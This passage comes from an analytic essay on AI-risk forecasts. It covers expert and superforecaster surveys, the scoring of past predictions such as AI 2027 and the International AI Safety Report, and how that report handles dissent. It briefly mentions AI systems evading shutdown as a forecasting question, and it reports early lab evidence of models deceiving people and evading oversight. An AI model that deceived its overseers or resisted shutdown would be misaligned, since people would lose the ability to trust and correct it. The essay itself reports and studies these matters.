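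### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, in which the two sides looked for evidence that would change their minds. The "concerned" camp was made up entirely of experts, and the sceptical camp mostly of superforecasters. Because the institute chose participants for their disagreement, their estimates don't show how common either view is.

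At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. In proportional terms, the two groups moved by similar amounts, since the concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth, but their final medians still differed by a factor of more than 100.

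The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected even this answer to close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty.

They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned camp 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon things might go badly and how well society would adapt. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, treats it as a test of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

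This pattern is slight evidence against the simplest explanations based on bias, because a general tendency toward alarm or reassurance should have kept the camps far apart on the thousand-year question too. But experts can also be loyal to a view about timing. An expert who has publicly warned of disaster within decades loses more by changing that date than by conceding a point about the year 3000.

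### A panel that answers every month

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first full report, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts. One can split the variance of a pooled forecast like this:

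total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means.

The first term is the uncertainty each expert reports, and the second is the disagreement among experts. If the second term is half the total, a reader who relies only on a typical expert's stated uncertainty will miss about half of the group's uncertainty.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts this chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

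Experts can therefore agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be and still give very different estimates of the overall risk. Suppose two experts accept both of these figures and consider only these two scenarios. If the first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the second gives it an 80% chance, they would estimate the risk at 3.6% and 8.4% respectively. A critic might accuse the second expert of alarmism, even though the two disagree only about the speed of progress.

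Which group is more worried also depends on the question. In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about extinction. But in 2026 they gave a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. So superforecasters do not simply dismiss AI risk. The public gave a lower chance than either group, 35%, although many critics think campaigners have frightened the public.

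Experts and superforecasters now hold similar views on AI's overall importance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants rated the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved without any organised debate. New evidence about AI may have brought the two groups closer together, which the tournament could not do. However, the scale measures only the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

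Some of the panel's questions require experts to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the progress of AI. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s...* (2025) that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Experts could all be certain that 23% of panellists will call the progress rapid without believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The newer question about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all non-physical jobs better than most professionals) also depends on whether most panellists will agree that it exists. The outcomes in the catastrophe questions do not have this problem, since deaths do not depend on a panel's opinion.

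### An evening at Harvard

A small survey from March 2026 shows persuasion, self-selection and possible social pressure at a single event. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superintelligent AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation with Soares, followed by audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

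The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven broad ranges, and 61% of them did not change their answer. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

The audience was already very worried when it arrived. Its initial mean was 34 points higher than the mean for AI researchers surveyed in 2023, a gap more than five times the shift during the event. Self-selection cannot account for that whole difference, because the Harvard question was asked more than two years later and told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Still, the comparison suggests that who attends an event can affect the audience's average answer much more than what they hear there.

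Among people who said they had known little about the topic, 60% became more worried after the talk and nobody became less worried. Two of the ten self-described experts became less worried, and none became more worried. Newcomers may have learned something that the experts already knew, or the experts may have been better at spotting weak arguments. Before the talk, people who knew more about the topic were no more worried than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that familiarity generally raises concern. But almost everyone in this audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so the sample is poorly suited to testing that relationship.

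Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing the speaker argue for one. The study had no control group and no follow-up weeks later to see whether the change lasted. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. These limitations don't make the numbers false, but a talk by a sceptic, followed by the same survey, would show how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from attending a persuasive event.

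### No survey of advocacy

The main estimates come from different people answering different questions:

| Survey | Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023, after debate | Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
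| Adversarial collaboration, 2023, after debate | Sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts | More than 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies are unimpeded | 50% before, 70% after |

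None of these surveys measured advocacy, and no published survey appears to have asked AI experts both for a probability of catastrophe and whether they sign open letters, lobby or work with a campaign group. Field asked about profession, and Grace and colleagues asked how much respondents had thought about the subject. Neither question identifies advocates, since many safety researchers never campaign and some of the best-known campaigners are academics.

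Advocates certainly take part. The respondents who agreed to let Grace and colleagues thank them by name include Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind a widely signed 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But the published answers are anonymous, so nobody can compare the signatories' estimates with other respondents'.

Without that information, surveys can show that groups differ but not which group is biased. Even if a survey found higher estimates among campaigners, it would not show whether campaigning had raised them.

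A repeated panel could better test whether advocacy raises risk estimates by asking its members each year about their public activities. If estimates rose before people signed letters or joined campaigns, worry probably led to the advocacy. If they rose only afterwards, advocacy would be a more plausible cause, although a new discovery about AI could have prompted someone to sign a letter first and revise their estimate later.

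## AI forecasts and assessments checked against later events

People who assess AI risk make long-range estimates and also forecasts that can be checked within a few years. Enough of those forecasts have now reached their dates to ask whether the forecasters consistently erred in the same direction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Among them were four questions about AI, on which experts and superforecasters gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

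| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results probably had the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts gave that surprise two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times as much probability.

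The experts' advantage on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from technology rather than better knowledge. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slow. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

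Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a government would have gained much more from pooling the forecasts than from picking the most accurate group.

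The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This counts equally against the ideas that people who worry more about long-term risks are generally worse forecasters and that they are better ones. However, the questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so the result is only weak evidence about whether worry goes with accuracy on AI in particular.

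An earlier contest had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

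### Worried forecasters in 2025

In the tournament, most people's forecasts of AI progress were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the survey answers of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI and posts on X. One might expect this group's forecasts to be too high. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at more than 10%.

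Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate. They forecast 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, they forecast 88% and the actual score was 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, they forecast 62% and the best score was 82%.

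Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three ratings by one company are too few to establish much, but nothing here suggests that worried people exaggerated the dangers. On biological weapons, they underestimated how much AI could help people with only basic training.

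Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Forecasters underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. This supports the tournament's finding that views about the distant future are a poor guide to the accuracy of short-run forecasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote the analysis with an interested party, the AI Futures Project, which is the group behind *AI 2027*. But the outcomes are mostly public numbers that anyone can check.

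### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters were much further off about mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when it would be settled was 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many Metaculus forecasters rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

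This miss might not show up in the results of a question the Forecasting Research Institute put to its expert panel in August and September 2025. The experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probability as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But the question follows the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules, which require at least two years to pass after a solution is published. The Riemann proof therefore cannot count before late 2028, and someone who gave a very low probability for 2027 will probably score well.

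In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland attributes a 2% forecast for 2027 to the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because of a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems within a year and a half. Press reports later suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move.

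Many panellists with low forecasts ignored or dismissed such corporate announcements. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, and his forecast was about two months early, but he was much closer than the Clay Institute's president, who had no product to sell. A commercial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

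### What can be scored in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim edition in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Most of their statements about the future are hard to check against later events, because they either depend on a trend continuing or allow for almost any outcome.

The May 2024 edition projected that, if trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use 40 to 100 times as much computing power in training as the largest models published in 2023. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI released in February 2025, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The projection may turn out too high, though outsiders may never be able to confirm this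 because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use in training.

The February 2026 edition extended another trend, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If that trend continued, AI would complete tasks of several days by 2030. Progress has been faster so far. The same month, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Each task was estimated to take a person more than eight hours. The post is by a METR employee whose forecast for the end of 2026 already looked too low.

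| Edition | Statement | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Training computation up 40 to 100 times by the end of 2026, if trends continue | No run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's by early 2026, by the AI Futures Project's uncertain estimate | Not scorable from public figures |
| May 2024 | No substantial evidence yet that AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks | Best Cybench score of 82% by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | A claim about 2024, now out of date |
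| January 2025 | Progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Rapid progress | Too vague to score |
| January 2025 | Current AI lacks the capabilities to cause loss of control | METR's October 2026 review still found models too limited for catastrophe | Consistent so far |
| January 2025 | Experts' views on loss of control in the next several years range from implausible to likely | No catastrophe | Too vague to score |
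| February 2026 | Software tasks of several days by 2030, if the trend continues | Some success on tasks longer than eight hours by February 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*) | Early evidence suggests too low |

The cyber statement shows why assessments are hard to score. It may have been a fair summary of the evidence in May 2024, but an official who used it to plan for 2026 would have underestimated what AI could do. Hacking competitions also lack defenders who respond to an attack, so a high Cybench score does not measure damage.

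A statement that AI progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid cannot be wrong. A panel that needs unanimous agreement can be expected to produce vague statements like this one, but it may also be an honest description of a field in which nobody knew how fast progress would be. Either way, the statement cannot be used to show that the panel was alarmist or complacent.

The 2026 edition also describes several possibilities for 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Events up to December 2026 fit a plateau worst. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, as one would expect early in an acceleration, but the estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. A shortage of electricity or chips could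 still cause a plateau in 2028. The evidence makes a slowdown before 2030 less likely, but it does not show whether progress will stay steady or accelerate.

### Warnings with dates

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most warnings about AI because its predictions for 2025 included numbers. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the world was about three months behind the scenario by the end of 2025, nine months after publication.

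AI 2027's largest early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. The scenario also put OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead of competitors, but the project now estimates the real lead at no more than two months. Its revenue prediction of $18 billion for the leading company was slightly below OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion.

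The 65% figure depends on choices by people who were grading their own work. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by category would have given 75%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. It also disclosed that a published graph of task length had contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but at 1.04 times when measured against a central run of the model behind the scenario.

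In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The new calculation left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the world had caught up with the scenario. The group calls public concern the scenario's biggest predictive error, although it suspects that it chose a poor measure. It also concedes that, contrary to the scenario, China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than it had assumed.

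*AI 2027* mostly predicted developments too early, whereas the tournament forecasters predicted them much too late. *AI 2027* was still closer to the actual speed of progress than people who expected little change. The prediction that matters most to its warning, an AI takeoff to superintelligence during 2027, is not due yet.

Another well-known warning, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. A scorecard also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade.

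Some predictions were wrong. Elon Musk, who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development but also runs an AI company, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2025) rightly bet against this. AI agents were also expected to take over substantial parts of many jobs in 2025, but Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* reports that nothing comparable to coding agents appeared in other kinds of work. It describes one case in which ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

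Some predicted harms have also not occurred. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In the 2025 survey, some forecasters expected AI's effects on jobs to cause a surge in public concern, but the surge did not occur that year.

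Other warnings are too vague to check. Häggström, a mathematician who warns of extinction, wrote in November 2026 that AI might be able to set off a spiral of self-improvement "within months". He gave no end date or measure of success, so it could be years before anyone can show the prediction was wrong.

### Sceptics by the same rule

Gary Marcus has made more predictions with specific dates than most sceptics. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He graded these himself, as the AI Futures Project did with its own, and some of them leave room for judgement. For example, it is hard to say what would show that faith in scaling (building ever larger models) had "dissipated".

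The clearest predictions were that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of a list of challenges Marcus had set with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Both count as correct, but someone who predicts each January that general intelligence won't arrive that year will be right every year until it does. In the 2022 tournament, the rule that predicted no change was at least as accurate as individual forecasters, but it would not have predicted the Olympiad gold medal. A long run of correct forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen is therefore weak evidence about when a dramatic change will come.

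Marcus did worse on a question about what AI could eventually do. In September 2024, as Häggström recounts, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped to prove the hypothesis 26 months later. Marcus also told Newport that the language models behind AI agents would never deliver on their makers' promises. No one can confirm a forecast of "never" by a particular date, so sceptics who want credit for their forecasts should include a year.

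People who issue warnings about AI have tended to predict events too soon, while sceptics have been good at predicting what would not happen within a year but poor at predicting how far AI might go. But this comparison rests on a few prominent people, whom critics remember because their predictions were striking. It cannot show how accurate a typical campaigner or sceptic is, or whether campaigning affected the forecasts.

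### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more often than they have overestimated them. That doesn't mean they have underestimated the risk of catastrophe too, because a catastrophe also requires that someone misuse a capable system or that the system pursue harmful goals, and that safeguards fail.

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that, by some date, AI will be able to help an amateur build a devastating weapon. If it can, the expert gives a 20% chance that someone will try to use it this way, and a 20% chance that the safeguards will then fail. The expert's estimate of the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%. If AI turns out to have this ability, the estimate should rise to 4%, provided nothing else changes. But if the discovery leads companies to improve their safeguards, so that the chance of failure drops from 20% to 2%, the estimate should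 be 0.4% again.

In 2025, OpenAI gave its models a higher rating for biological risk, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its own. The survey's median forecaster had given OpenAI's change only a 30% chance. Nobody is known to have used AI to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack that year. The forecasters had underestimated the capability, but these events don't show whether they had also underestimated the harm.

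Public concern was lower in 2025 than worried forecasters predicted, and the AI companies' security was weaker than *AI 2027* assumed. If public pressure and good security reduce risk, even these forecasters were too optimistic about how people would respond.

Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel suggest how much a surprise about AI capabilities should change an expert's estimate of risk. A hypothetical expert who gave rapid progress a 20% chance put the risk of catastrophe at 3.6%. Learning for certain that progress will be rapid should raise this to 10%, the panel's median for that case. A government should take this nearly threefold increase seriously, but a sceptic would still not expect a catastrophe. To go above 10%, the expert would also have to decide that rapid progress is more dangerous than they had assumed, and benchmark scores alone are not a reason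 to do so.

The absence of a catastrophe so far also gives sceptics little support. Three years would pass without one about 97% of the time if the annual chance were 1%, and about 99.97% of the time if it were 0.01%.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Campaigners can correctly reply that a predicted harm may fail to arrive because people heeded the warning. James Hansen's 1988 forecast of global warming was too high partly because governments restricted ozone-damaging gases that also warm the planet. Judging his forecast by temperature alone would treat the effect of those restrictions as a forecasting error.

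The reply that action prevented the predicted harm can excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence of its own. A campaigner should be able to name the action and show that it came early enough. Scientists checking Hansen's forecast could measure greenhouse gases and calculate how much of the error they explained. The reply is less convincing for OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. Withholding the model could have prevented misuse for nine months, but it cannot explain why the fears did not come true after the full release, unless the delay had given other people time to prepare. The reply also cannot excuse a forecast that capabilities would arrive sooner than they did, unless somebody slowed development. For example, it cannot excuse a forecast that was too high for the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025, because no government held that score back.

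Sceptics can benefit from the same confusion. If governments impose strict rules and nothing terrible happens, sceptics will seem to have been right about the danger being small, even though the rules may have removed it.

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by making predictions that apply only if nobody intervenes. In its August update, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because they describe what might happen if it does not. But if a government does slow development, nobody can check the forecasts against what happened. Campaigners who want both to warn people and to build a track record should therefore publish a second forecast that assumes the policies they expect, and state in advance which policies would count as an intervention.

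## How the International AI Safety Report treats disagreement

Several statements in the International AI Safety Report were too vague to score against later events. They may be vague because nobody knew how fast AI would develop, or because people who disagreed had to agree on a text. The project's rules and the changes in wording between its three editions give some idea of which explanation is right.

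The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the government's notice about how the project works, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim edition with 75 contributing experts came out in May 2024, a full edition with 96 in January 2025, and another with more than 100 in February 2026.

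### A chair with the final say

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for writing the report. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on scope and content, including wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts at meetings the chair runs. A secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the edits.

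When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The IPCC handles its summaries very differently. Every government must accept every line, so any one of them can block a figure it finds too high. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio could print such a figure, and the panel could only object in a footnote. His final say prevents any single panel member from blocking the text, but it also means that any bias he has could affect every page.

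In practice, a chair has good reasons to print few objections. Governments pay attention to the report because experts from many countries stand behind it, and a long appendix of objections would weaken that effect. Bengio, the report's chair, has said that the wider the consensus, the better. A chair who wanted no objections would have to write only sentences that every panel member could tolerate, which would amount to a unanimity rule. Outsiders cannot tell how close Bengio came to this, because they don't know how many objections he was willing to print.

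Under these rules, only panel members, whom governments nominate, have a right to record dissent. The writers and senior advisers do not, although they include some of the best-known people on both sides of the debate. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views, so a writer could disagree with a passage without readers learning which one.

The rules applied only to the first two publications. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for the latest edition, in which the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and the chair had ultimate responsibility. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback. Bengio, Clare and colleagues don't say who prevails if the chair and the writers disagree.

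### One dissenter on the record

The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) included a page headed "Differing views". Both entries came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, one of the panel's 32 members.

Seoighe's first objection was that the general tone was "excessively negative". The interim edition stated that people's choices would shape the future of AI, but Seoighe thought its language could still suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously. The second entry recommended that future editions cover generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and how people get information. It also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

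The only recorded dissent was that the text was too gloomy and neglected harms to society. Nobody recorded an objection that it understated the danger of extinction. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views, although the rules for the 2025 edition also allowed dissent in footnotes.

Only one member recorded a dissent, but some of the other 31 may also have disagreed with parts of the report. Many of them were officials or government advisers, and any objection would have been published under their own name and their country's. If only one in ten members who disagreed with something recorded an objection, one recorded dissenter would imply about ten who disagreed. Some members may also have had no objections left because they had won changes to the drafts.

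The contributors also describe their disagreements less explicitly than before. In 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", but in 2026 they wrote only that they "differ on some points". A year of new evidence may have brought them closer together, or an editor may have shortened the wording.

### The United States leaves the list

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as a panel member. The 2026 edition lists 29 nominating countries instead of 30, and only the United States is missing.

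Bengio confirmed that the United States gave feedback on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The reason is unclear, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. American officials may have objected to the content, or they may have been withdrawing from international commitments generally, since the United States also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

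The departure therefore can't be counted as scientific dissent, but it makes the remaining agreement harder to interpret. Unlike a panel member who records an objection to a paragraph, a government that leaves gives readers nothing to weigh. If the United States left because it found the text alarmist, the panel now looks more united partly because its strongest critic has gone. This selection effect would occur even if no remaining member changed their mind.

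### Sceptics and campaigners among the contributors

Bengio recruited some people who do not share his worries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Narayanan was a senior adviser to all three editions, and Kapoor was in the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 editions. Princeton University, where both work, publicised its researchers' part in the 2025 edition in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

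On the other side, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of AI, also advised on all three editions. Geoffrey Hinton became an adviser for the 2025 edition. The informal reviewers of the 2026 edition included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but the industry reviewers of both full editions included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. Civil society groups also reviewed both full editions.

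The involvement of well-known sceptics counts against the idea that the report is simply a campaign document. Narayanan has agreed to be named in it three times, which suggests that he finds it at least tolerable. But the names do not show who influenced what. The writers can reject senior advisers' advice, and Kapoor was one of about 30 writers in 2026. A group that mixes prominent sceptics and campaigners may also be more divided than the field as a whole, in which case an accurate account of the group's disagreements would exaggerate how divided the field is.

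### A chair who campaigns

Britain knew that Bengio campaigned on AI risk when it appointed him, because his views were already public. In 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and later the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2025 he, Hinton and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

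In the October statement, Bengio called for a ban that would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe. He also chairs the report, whose rules require it to state where experts agree. At the time, the 2026 edition, which covers evidence published up to December 2025, was still in preparation. The statement doesn't give the report the role of determining whether scientists agree, but a chair who wants the ban has some reason to be slow to announce such a consensus.

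LawZero, which works on AI that makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own, also gives Bengio an interest in particular solutions. Bengio and colleagues include this approach among the research directions that might reduce the risk of losing control, and suggest that such systems could help to oversee less trustworthy ones. They give it only a few sentences, alongside several rival approaches, so they are hardly promoting it. They also list LawZero among Bengio's affiliations, but the contributor list does not mention open letters, so an official who knew nothing about him would not learn from it that he campaigns.

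If Bengio's campaigning dominated the report, its text would probably match what he says elsewhere. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, given shortly before the 2026 edition came out, he made some remarks as chair and others explicitly as a researcher. The table compares his public positions with the 2026 edition on the same questions.

| Question | Bengio's public position | 2026 edition | Difference |
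|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI systems deceive people and evade oversight? | Some concerns were only theoretical until this year, and evidence is now appearing | Early forms appear in laboratory tests, where models usually fail in basic ways or get caught | Bengio is more worried |
| Is AI helping hackers more than defenders? | AI's usefulness to hackers has grown far faster than the ability to detect and block its use | It is uncertain which side will benefit more | Bengio is more worried |
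| What should governments do? | Seek an international agreement and ban superintelligence for now | No policy recommendations | Bengio goes further |
| Will researchers learn to align AI in time? | He does not know | It is unclear whether current research directions will be enough | Little or none |

Bengio's statements were more urgent than the report's text on three of the four questions, and milder on none. The differences are partly in emphasis. The 2026 edition also reports growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, and Bengio's comment on hackers was about efforts to block misuse, not the overall balance between attack and defence. The report's rules forbid policy recommendations, so the difference on what governments should do was inevitable.

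Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026, in his role at the UN, he stated that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The interim edition's conclusion had made a similar point two years earlier, that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced AI. Both statements are about missing guarantees, but the emphasis on catastrophe makes the later one sound much more alarming.

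These comparisons suggest that either Bengio restrained himself as chair or his colleagues restrained him, but the text could still be biased. For example, if a fair summary of the field would put some risk at 5% and the chair personally put it at 20%, a text that implied 10% would be lower than the chair's estimate but double the fair one. Finding out whether this happened would require comparing successive drafts with the comments on them, or knowing what a different chair would have published from the same material.

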